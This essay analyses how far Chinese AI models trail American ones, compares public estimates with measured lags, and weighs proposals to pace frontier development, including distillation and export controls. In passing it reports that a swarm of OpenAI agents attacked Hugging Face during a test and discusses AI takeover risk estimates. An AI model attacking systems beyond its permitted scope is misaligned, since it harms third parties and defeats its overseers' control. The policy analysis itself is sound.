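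In June Sacks told an industry audience that China was "not years and years behind" and that too much regulation could damage American innovation (Alper, 2025, *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says*). The White House then explained that he meant models; Chinese chips were one to two years behind (TrendForce, *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*). That month Sacks also told Bloomberg that China was at most two years behind in chip design and was good at evading export controls, according to The Japan Times.

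Sacks also changed his goal, from keeping American AI ahead to getting it widely used. The Biden administration's diffusion rule was written to limit the spread of American AI chips. The Trump administration rescinded it, and Sacks argued that "diffusion of our technology should be a good word". Zuhair, of the technology site Wccftech, wrote that Sacks feared other countries would buy Chinese equipment if American rules got in the way, as Gulf states had done with Huawei's telecoms equipment. A lead measured in months matters little to a country that judges success by how widely its technology is used, and such a country would lose customers as well as time if it paused for safety.

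Schmidt argued against early regulation when he thought the lead was two or three years, and Sacks argued against it when he thought the lead was three to six months. Neither used the size of the lead to decide how much time was available for safety work. Amodei's estimates of the actual gap also hardly changed, but he was unusual in saying what he would do with a longer lead.

### No change

In January 2025 Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call. A year later he said three times in nine days that the United States led China "by a lot" or "by a tremendous amount". The fact check *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) rated this half true because the U.S. lead in chips was large but its lead in models was only months.

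Tuquero also quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who said in September 2025 that China was "nanoseconds" behind. Nvidia wanted to sell more chips to China, which is easier to justify if export controls have already failed to preserve an American lead.

Specialists mostly gave wider ranges and changed their estimates less. In May 2025 the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated a lead of three to six months, using public rankings based on head-to-head comparisons of models. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another of Tuquero's experts, expected a Chinese company to match each new leading American model after six to 18 months. The China analyst Kyle Chan testified to the House of Representatives in April 2026 that the lead was "several months or more". These estimates fit the measurements, though a range as wide as Sheehan's would fit many different results.

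### Did the estimates follow the measurements?

The table lists the main statements alongside the backward-looking lag at the time. It omits Sacks's estimate for chips because the measurements cover only models.

| Date | Person | Stated American lead | What it covers | Measured lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Schmidt | "A couple years" | AI in general | At least 7 |
| May 2024 | Schmidt | 2–3 years | AI in general | Up to 14 |
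| September 2024 | Lee | 6–9 months | Best language models | About 7 |
| November 2024 | Schmidt | None, with China ahead | AI in general | About 6 |
| January 2025 | Sacks | 3–6 months | Models | 3–4 |
| January 2025 | Altman | "Less of a lead" | OpenAI's models | 3–4 |
| March 2025 | Lee | 3 months, with China ahead in places | Core technologies | About 5 |
| May 2025 | Altman | "Not a huge amount of time" | AI in general | About 6 |
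| June 2025 | Sacks | 3–6 months | Models | About 6 |
| September 2025 | Huang | "Nanoseconds" | AI in general | About 5 |
| January 2026 | Hassabis | 6 months | Models | 7.5–8.5 |
| January 2026 | Trump | "By a lot" | AI in general | 7.5–8.5 |
| November 2026 | Lee | 6–12 months | Open-weight models | 3–5 |

The last column is approximate and combines several methods. The October 2023 figure is the time since OpenAI released GPT-4, which no Chinese model had yet passed. The September 2024 figure is Epoch AI's long-run average, and the November 2024 figure is V3's lag when it came out a month later. For March and May 2025, the count starts at the end of October 2024, when a line drawn between the scores of o1-preview and o1 reaches R1's score.

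The estimates mostly changed in response to news. Schmidt changed his mind because of models released in the previous few weeks. Lee's estimate of a three-month lag was about right for R1 on the day it came out, but he gave it two months later, when no better Chinese model had appeared and the lag had grown to about five months.

During 2025 the measured lag roughly doubled, but nobody in the table publicly lengthened their estimate. The press reports a new Chinese model but not a six-month wait for a better one. Hassabis gave his shorter estimate when the lag was longer than it had been a year earlier. Lee gave a longer figure in November 2026, but by then the backward-looking lag had shrunk again. His range does fit the forward-looking gap of 10 to 12 months, which had grown with the new American models that autumn.

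In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, the press overstated how much the American lead had shrunk. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, published in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns, Chow (2026) wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk "from months to weeks". One way of counting on the Artificial Analysis index gave a lead of five to seven weeks, but the better-supported range was four to six months. Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea concluded more cautiously in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* that K3 showed the success of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was "not a one-off".

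News reports also exaggerated how far behind China had been, which makes its later catch-up look faster than it was. Chow recalls that some experts in late 2022 thought American technology was at least three years ahead, and DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) describes China as starting "up to five years behind". In May 2024, a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which was better than anything released in 2022. If those experts meant models, the lead they put at three years or more turned out to be about a year and a half.

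### Gwern's case against Chinese AI

Writers on AI safety had particular reason to care whether China was racing, because opponents of a slowdown kept answering that China would carry on regardless. A slowdown was therefore easier to defend if China wasn't trying to win. The most detailed argument that it wasn't trying to win appeared in November 2024 in *The State of Chinese AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, who called the argument an "extreme bear case".

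Gwern argued that China probably had hundreds of thousands of Nvidia's H100s, but that they were scattered in small lots. In Gwern's view, the export controls worked by making it hard for one company to assemble a large, reliable data centre and train a frontier model on it for three months or more. Companies with scattered chips could train small models or run existing ones, but they earned almost nothing because so many others offered the same service. They therefore copied what American developers had already shown to be possible. Founders who failed might have to repay investors from their own savings, and few people wanted to take political risks. Gwern thought these problems would hold China back even without the export controls.

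In the bear case, China will match every American achievement only after the frontier has moved on, always "just 6 months behind", and catching up may get harder as training runs grow. As tests, Gwern suggested that readers ask after six months where the research result everyone was rushing to imitate had come from, after 12 months whether the best AI data centre was in mainland China, and after 18 months whether they used a Chinese model for their hardest tasks because it was undeniably better.

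The six-month test, due in May 2025, had a mixed result. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models, but the first strong one with a published recipe was R1, from China. Gwern passed the other two tests. American companies were spending far more on data centres. According to Chan, Microsoft alone was investing about $80 billion in 2025, while Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion over three years. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind the American frontier.

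These tests are easy to pass, though. Gwern would have passed the last two even if China had been two weeks behind, a gap that would leave an American developer almost no time for safety. The forecast of a steady six-month lag is more useful, and it was close to Epoch AI's average of seven months.

Gwern's explanation held up less well. Gwern wrote that open models such as DeepSeek's were good for "only some things". A month later DeepSeek released V3, which it had trained on 2,048 chips, so the lack of a giant data centre hadn't yet stopped a Chinese company from getting close. That lack may matter more now. In November 2026 a shortage of computing power threatened to delay the next large models from Z.ai and Moonshot, as one would expect from Gwern's argument.

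Gwern also doubted that there was a race. *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy* (Larks, 2024) reproduces a comment in which Gwern draws on the physicist Steve Hsu's report of a trip to China. As Gwern read him, the Chinese felt that they could let the Americans spend the money and then catch up a few years later. Gwern asked what the United States would do if it reached AGI a year or two before China. It could sabotage Chinese projects, seek a ban at the United Nations, sell China a licence or just enjoy the economic growth. Gwern thought the people urging a race had no answer, and that winning might prompt China to start a crash programme, which it didn't yet have.

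The evidence for Chinese indifference was weak. A commenter, 1a3orn, quoted Hsu as saying that China would not "fall way behind" and had national plans for data centres and chips. Hsu then wrote that the Chinese government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier. Gwern had admitted to holding the bear case only tentatively and to knowing no Mandarin.

### The argument on LessWrong

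After R1, a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI risk, accused the forum's community of refusing to admit its mistakes. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* collects predictions that it presents as confidently wrong in the same direction. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns against the race to AGI, had said there was "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries". A user called Eva_B had written that China had neither the resources nor any interest in competing to build AGI. The post also criticises Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, for a remark that one reader took to mean that China's government would prefer narrow AI it could control.

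Leahy replied that his statement had been true when he made it two years earlier, when only American companies were stoking the race, and that others had joined since. He compared the criticism to blaming someone for saying in 2006 that there was no recession. This is a fair defence of his statement as a description of that time. But people were using such statements to judge whether a Western slowdown was safe, and his didn't stay true for the several years that judgment required.

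The journalist Garrison Lovely had a stronger defence, because he had objected in 2024 that a long government report offered no evidence that China was racing towards AGI, and had said explicitly that he wasn't asserting the opposite. He accepted that DeepSeek had made China's leaders more interested in AGI, and that part of Gwern's argument looked weaker in hindsight. But he noted that V3 and R1 hadn't advanced the frontier. He said he would change his mind if he saw dramatic government action, such as concentrating computing power in a state project, as China does in *AI 2027*.

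Other replies distinguished ability from intention. One reader asked whether anyone had ever doubted that China could follow quickly. Schmidt had, when he estimated the American lead at two or three years, but Gwern had predicted that it could. Another reader pointed out that a company can want good language models without believing in AGI.

Lee's remarks in November 2026 support those who doubt that China is trying to win AGI. He said that Chinese companies exist mainly to make money, "not so much to win AGI", and that they released open models because of competition rather than a government plan. As evidence on the other side, Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025 and that President Xi called for an "independent, controllable" AI system, though this does not amount to the state project that Lovely had described.

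The post's author was right that people had underestimated Chinese developers but then overestimated them, insisting that China had "obviously caught up" and was even in the lead, when the measured lag was about half a year. The best summary of what readers should have learned came from a commenter, who said that people had been wrong to think China was too far behind to matter and had not expected its models to be open, but that the idea that China would refuse to slow down was still only the author's theory.

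### Forecasts that have come due

Altman's January 2025 forecast was right on both counts. OpenAI released a better model, o3, that April, and Chinese developers took at least seven and a half months to match it, roughly half as long as they had taken with GPT-4. Sheehan has also been right so far. When he gave his range in January 2026, the best American model was GPT-5.2 Pro. Kimi K3 passed it in July, seven months after GPT-5.2 Pro was released.

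Sacks predicted in January 2025 that American companies would act against distillation within a few months, and that this would "definitely slow down" the copying. China's lag did grow that year, but DW reports that the White House was still complaining of distillation on an "industrial scale" in April 2026. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told DW that K3's success owed much to Moonshot's talent and resources. It's therefore hard to credit American countermeasures with lengthening the lag in 2025.

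Lee predicted in September 2024 that AI apps would spread much faster in China than in the United States by early 2025. That prediction cannot be scored well because figures on AI use are unreliable. Dborin's trend line, which projected that open models would catch up on 3 December 2026, clearly failed.

The forecasts of when China would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview are harder to judge. Amodei's range began in November 2026, and scaling01's projections ran from late December 2026 to March 2027. Anthropic's Jack Clark expected open-weight Chinese models to match Mythos Preview between April and October 2027.

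All of these dates were probably too late for general ability, since Moonshot's K3.1 Pro seems to have reached Mythos Preview's level in October. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights five months before Clark's range began. scaling01 had expected progress to follow a smooth trend, and Moonshot beat that trend by further training a model it had already released.

Mythos Preview alarmed people because of its hacking ability, though, and Clark may have been thinking of that. In July, K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. If K3.1 Pro is still well behind, Clark's dates could yet prove right for hacking.

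## How much delay each lead would pay for

Aschenbrenner and Amodei both used six months as their example of a delay for safety. If the leader stops for that long, its lead shrinks by six months if the follower keeps its normal speed (r = 1), and by three months if the follower slows to half speed (r = 0.5). The table applies this calculation to the leads from the main plans and measurements.

| Lead in months | Where the figure comes from | Kind of figure | Left at normal speed | Left at half speed |
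|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Aschenbrenner's good case, Amodei's example | Hoped for | 18 | 21 |
| 12 | Bottom of Anthropic's range for 2028 | Possible future | 6 | 9 |
| 8 | CAISI on DeepSeek V4 Pro | Measured | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 | Measured | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | Epoch AI on open-weight models in early 2026 | Measured | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | Aschenbrenner's bad case, *AI 2027* in August 2027 | Imagined | −4 | −1 |

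Only the two longest leads would leave a comfortable margin at normal speed, and nobody has measured either. A lead of seven or eight months would barely outlast the stop. With a four-month lead, the result depends entirely on whether China slows down too.

The measured leads are based on how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now. The formula uses the time Chinese models would take to catch up, which may be longer. In December 2026, Chinese models were about three to five months behind by the backward-looking measure, but at their recent pace they would have needed ten to twelve months to match Anthropic's Fable 5.2. If American developers had stopped at Fable 5.2 for six months, they would have ended the pause four to six months ahead by the forward-looking measure, but one to three months behind by the backward-looking one.

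Forecasts can also overstate the lead. If the United States had stopped for six months at Mythos Preview, it would have kept a lead of only about two weeks, because China seems to have matched that model's general ability in six and a half months, sooner than forecast.

### The proposals to slow down

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter signed by more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. Amodei took up the idea in his September 2026 essay. He had seen little point in the pause proposed in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.

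Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and during a test, a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet. He believed "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make them safe.

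His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order. In the first, each company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

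In November, Amodei outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He still considered stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

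A delay of one or two years is two to four times as long as the six months in Amodei's 2025 example. If China kept its normal speed, the delay would use up 12 to 24 months of lead, which is more than any current measurement supports. If China slowed to half speed, an eight-month lead would cover a one-year delay with two months to spare, but a two-year delay would put the United States four months behind. Amodei thinks coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. For a delay of one or two years, that would require China to slow down almost as much as the United States does, or the lead to grow considerably first.

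The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, would prefer to start with an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, which it calls Plan A. In its fallback, "Domestic-first Plan A", the United States would first regulate its own companies strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level, which the group expects to require a long slowdown. The United States would seek an agreement later if other countries didn't introduce similar rules on their own.

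AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways to do this:

- The simplest is a temporary pause, in which companies may use their computing power only to serve customers.
- A looser rule reserves at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish. Publication removes most of the incentive to pass off other research as safety work, because competitors would get the results free.
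- Companies could instead use AI for their own research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- The group's preferred system is a limit on risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company.

As an example of the last option, the group supposes that AI, at full speed, would take 18 months to go from automating all programming to beating top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of a takeover. Pacing might cut that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group converts the 40% into a takeover risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At exactly 1%, the total risk would reach 40% after 17 months. If pacing stretched the period to 30 months, the limit would have to be just under 0.6% to keep the same total, so a longer delay reduces the total risk only if it also lowers the monthly risk.

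AI Futures Project thinks that if the United States slowed down, China might do the same or might join an agreement later. If China did neither, the United States could stay slow for a while and speed up again when China came close. The group puts the current American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms.

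Those two estimates together imply a value for r. If China needs twelve months to cover four months of progress, it is moving at a third of normal speed, and if it covers eight months of progress in that time, it is moving at two-thirds. A six-month halt would then use up half of the lead, for any lead in that range. But the group doesn't say how it reached the twelve months, and a forward-looking lead can be that long even if China doesn't slow down. If the true forward-looking lead is eleven months, the twelve-month estimate implies an r of about 0.9.

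### What the gap would become if American developers slowed

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, posted on LessWrong on 1 December 2026, tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that anyone planning to pace AI should ask how far behind China would be if American developers slowed down. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, researchers and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part comes through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, researchers who return home, practice tasks bought from American suppliers, and the use of American models as research assistants.

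An earlier essay, *America First* (mtslive), points out that two common claims conflict. American companies often warn that China will overtake them if they slow down, but they also say that Chinese developers progress by copying them. If the second claim is true, an American slowdown would slow China too, and no treaty would be needed. The essay describes its evidence as mostly "a few interesting tweets" and proposes measuring how much each Chinese release depends on American models.

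A simple model shows what that measurement would be worth. Suppose that a share h of China's normal progress is homegrown and continues whatever happens, while the rest rises and falls with the American pace. If American developers slow down enough to delay their later models by E months, then:

lead left = L − hE

With an eight-month lead and a homegrown share (h) of one half, a six-month delay leaves the United States five months ahead, and a year's delay leaves it two months ahead. In this model, stopping for six months and working at half speed for a year both shorten the lead by three months, but the slowdown lets researchers study newer AI models in the meantime. The United States could delay almost indefinitely if h were close to zero, but would lose a month of lead for every month of delay if h were 1.

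The model is too optimistic about some of the American sources, because they wouldn't disappear when American developers slowed down:

| American source | During an American stop |
|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | Keep arriving unless enforcement improves |
| Distillation | Works until Chinese models nearly match the American models on offer |
| Bought practice tasks | Existing ones stay on sale, but suppliers make fewer new ones |
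| Espionage and returning researchers | Existing secrets can still leak, but there are fewer new ones |
| American models as research assistants | Keep helping at their present level |

For a short stop, r is therefore likely to be higher than the homegrown share. The United States would have to cut off access at the same time to bring r down to that share. This is why tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation, which they think contributes a good deal and is relatively easy to fix.

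### How much China depends on distillation

To distil a model, a developer sends it many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model can learn to reason or write code like the stronger one without all the costly trial and error. Epoch AI illustrates this with Qwen models that learned from DeepSeek's R1. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on the AIME mathematics competition, compared with 80% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion scored only 29%, so a much smaller model can't learn everything from R1.

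Epoch AI's essay suggests, with little confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach a given level of general capability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. One piece of evidence is the open model Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth as much training text. Its training involved more than distillation, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold reduction in that case. Savings on a single skill can be far larger, and reached several orders of magnitude for the Qwen models on one set of mathematics problems.

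A three- to fivefold saving equals roughly six to eight months of progress if computing power and algorithms together improve tenfold a year, the rate Aschenbrenner used. That agrees with Anthropic's claim that distillation had shortened the American lead by six to nine months, which makes the claim more plausible. But both inputs to the calculation rest on guesses.

Anthropic also supplied most of the public evidence on scale. SCSP, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, collected Anthropic's accusations against four Chinese companies in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026). Together, the accusations involve about 45 million exchanges with Claude through some 49,000 fraudulent accounts. SCSP notes that nobody has independently checked the counts, which cover different periods.

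Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, and that around 4 billion are enough to distil R1. If MiniMax's average of about 7,700 tokens per exchange holds for the others, the accusations imply these amounts:

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic reported | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 220 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
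| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion |

Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot would have had more than enough data to make a difference. DeepSeek would have had less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. But its models were about as good as Moonshot's at the end of 2025, so the distillation that Anthropic detected can't explain their performance. DeepSeek may have escaped detection or used other companies' models. SCSP describes "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests to American models and hide who sent them, though not every customer is distilling.

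In 2026, American federal agencies made a broader accusation, that six Chinese companies had trained on American models. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports the accusation but adds that analysts also credit the companies' own efficiency. Prominent American developers also build products on open Chinese models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. If China moved ahead during a pause and kept publishing its models, American developers could learn from them and catch up faster than they could alone.

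The strongest reason to think that Chinese developers could manage without distillation is that a model needs reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, and Epoch AI doubts that copied answers can replace it. A developer that has built the tasks and software for this training keeps them when it loses access to Claude. Chinese developers therefore have another source of progress, but this does not show how fast they would progress with it alone.

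Even if distillation shortens the lag a lot, that wouldn't prove that r is low. Suppose a Chinese developer would be 15 months behind on its own and is seven months behind with distillation. It could be improving as fast as the Americans in both cases, with distillation cutting its lag by eight months once and then keeping it at seven. If American developers stopped and cut off access, it would keep what it had already learned and might continue at nearly its old speed, so r would be close to 1. If it needed new answers from American models for half of every improvement, r would be about 0.5. Anthropic's figures are compatible with either value of r.

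American planners should therefore treat half speed as an optimistic assumption for a six-month stop, especially if American companies keep selling access to their best models.

### Chips, theft and faster research

A shortage of chips slows Chinese developers whether or not American developers stop. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It thought the gap in computing power was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years.

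A planner can easily count a chip shortage twice. Suppose China needs eight months to catch up at normal speed, but a shortage slows it to two-thirds of that speed. It now needs 12 months, so a six-month stop leaves six. A planner who starts with 12 months and also sets r at two-thirds gets eight months left instead of six. Ahmed attributes the warning that China could fall nine months behind partly to export controls and partly to a crackdown on distillation, so the nine months already include some of the slowdown.

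In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) bases the case for pacing mainly on chips. Parrack estimates that the US has nine times as much computing power as China, and considers this advantage more reliable than a few months' lead in research. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. It could then match the Chinese company's research speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers, without losing any of its lead.

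If American research were 1.9 times as fast as Chinese research, the lead should grow by almost a month every month, but the measured gap didn't grow for most of 2023 to 2026. Either Chinese developers cancelled out most of the advantage, presumably by copying, or computing power matters less than Parrack estimates. The advantage would also shrink if China pooled its chips in one project. Parrack discusses this objection and the possibility that export controls fail.

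The AI Futures Project's proposed rules would go much further than slowing American companies to China's pace. They leave 5% of computing power for making models more capable, and the group assumes that safety research adds the equivalent of another 5%. An American company with 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese rival would then have about a third as much for improving capabilities as a rival that used all of its own. By Parrack's estimate of how computing power affects speed, the American company's research would be roughly 60% as fast as the rival's. An eight-month lead would last about 19 months if China copied nothing.

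Theft changes the lead all at once, so it doesn't fit into r. In *AI 2027*, one stolen model cuts the American lead from six months to two. Parrack calls a lead that a spy could erase overnight "functionally illusory", and he and the AI Futures Project conclude that slowing down could leave the United States further ahead. Suppose an American company with an eight-month lead keeps racing, and a theft cuts its lead to two months. Stopping for six months to secure its models would instead have left it two months ahead if China went at full speed, or five months ahead if China went at half speed.

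In that example, stopping is at least as good as racing. This assumes that the theft would succeed without the stop and that six months is enough to prevent it. But a task force working on the highest level of security for American companies was aiming to reach it in three years. A shorter stop could still make theft harder, and the company would have nothing better for thieves to steal in the meantime.

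When AI research speeds up, each month of lead represents a larger capability gap. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. In ECI points, China was no closer to the United States in November 2025 than in November 2023, when the Chinese model Yi-34B was only about eight points behind GPT-4 by Epoch AI's scores. SCSP presents the gap between the two countries as rapid convergence, from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025 and nine that November, but September 2023 is an unusually early starting point.

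The same gap of eight or nine points was worth more than a year at the old pace and about seven months at the new one. China could thus seem to catch up in time while staying equally far behind in ability. The effect also works in reverse, because a gap of six months now contains much more progress:

| Period | Approximate pace of the frontier (ECI points a year) | Progress in six months (points) |
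|---|---|---|
| Before April 2024 | 7 | Under 4 |
| September 2024 to spring 2026 | 14 | 7 |
| April to November 2026 | 22–28 | 11–14 |

At the latest pace, a country six months behind would trail by more than GPT-5 trailed GPT-5.5. scaling01 describes a similar pattern in software, where the length of task that models can handle doubles about every four months. At that rate, the leading country's models could handle tasks 1.4 times as long with a two-month lead, 2.8 times as long with a six-month lead and 64 times as long with a two-year lead.

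This makes a long lead more valuable, but it also makes a mistake about r more serious. If Chinese developers worked at normal speed for the first half of a six-month stop and AI then doubled their speed, they would make nine months of normal progress. An eight-month American lead would become a one-month deficit. They might get this boost by using American models for research during the stop.

The AI Futures Project's rule about older models has a related weakness. The group likes the rule because it would slow research most when AI is most capable and would give the public new models before the companies' own researchers could use them. But Chinese researchers with access to a newly released American model wouldn't have to wait nine months to use it, so the rule would work against its purpose unless American companies could keep Chinese developers from using their new models.

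The AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing by the time AI can fully automate programming, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. It argues that extra months are most useful late in an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greatest and AI can do more of the safety research. A country that uses its lead earlier may have little left by then, but pacing early would give officials practice and companies time to improve their security. The group's members disagree about whether strong measures would already be worthwhile.

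### Agreement with China instead of a lead

If both countries slow down equally, the lead stays the same. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by slowing down on its own, but years and perhaps decades through an international agreement. In its *AI 2040*, action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. No lead that anyone has measured or proposed is long enough to allow a ten-year delay.

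Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal that lets both countries take the time they need without fear that the other will race ahead. Governments would monitor the world's main sources of computing power. Some signs in 2026 suggested that China might talk. Before a September meeting between the two governments, the Center for American Progress urged American officials to bring up pacing directly. The Center didn't expect a treaty, but thought recent incidents with rogue AI made it foolish not to try. Amodei later welcomed a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents.

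Amodei's September essay combined pacing with a renewed call for tighter chip export controls, which is harder for China to accept. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof of a search for "technological hegemony". Chinese researchers objected that Amodei wanted cooperation and containment at once.

Export controls give the United States more time if talks fail, but they also give China a reason to doubt that the talks are about safety. The AI Futures Project's domestic-first version partly avoids this problem because American companies would slow down before anyone asked China to. But China could benefit from their restraint.

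The usual objection to an agreement is that a country could cheat, and the formula shows roughly how quickly cheating would use up a lead. If the United States stopped completely and China secretly continued at a quarter of its normal speed, an eight-month lead would last 32 months, or 16 months if China continued at half speed. A lead therefore makes an agreement safer for the country that has it, since inspectors need only catch a large violation before the lead runs out.

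Whether China could cheat on that scale depends on how easily it could hide its computers. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers an attempt to avoid monitored data centres by linking ordinary devices. Training one frontier model that way would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could arrange in secret. The largest successful training run across many sites had reached only about 0.1% of a frontier model's scale, even with specialised AI chips. Unregistered AI chips are a more serious problem, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to start limiting them before any agreement exists.

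Governments would also need time to negotiate and to build the means of inspection. mtslive cites the World Trade Organization as an example of how badly talks among many countries can go, and thinks a treaty between two would have its own difficulties. The AI Futures Project warns that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips to reassure the other. Pacing AI development at home could give governments time to prepare, but the group estimates only about a year.

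Some critics worry more about the inspections than about cheating. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a LessWrong discussion of surveillance and abuse of power, a defender of Plan A concedes that the two governments could start with the plan and then move to a more authoritarian version. But the defender argues that the alternatives carry the same danger, and that Plan A would still work without its ban on open-weight models.

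An agreement could also end suddenly. Both countries would by then have large stocks of chips they had not been using to make AI more capable, and the AI Futures Project expects they could use these for a very fast race. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", which would threaten both sides' computing power if the agreement collapsed. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, treats this as a version of the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in 2025.
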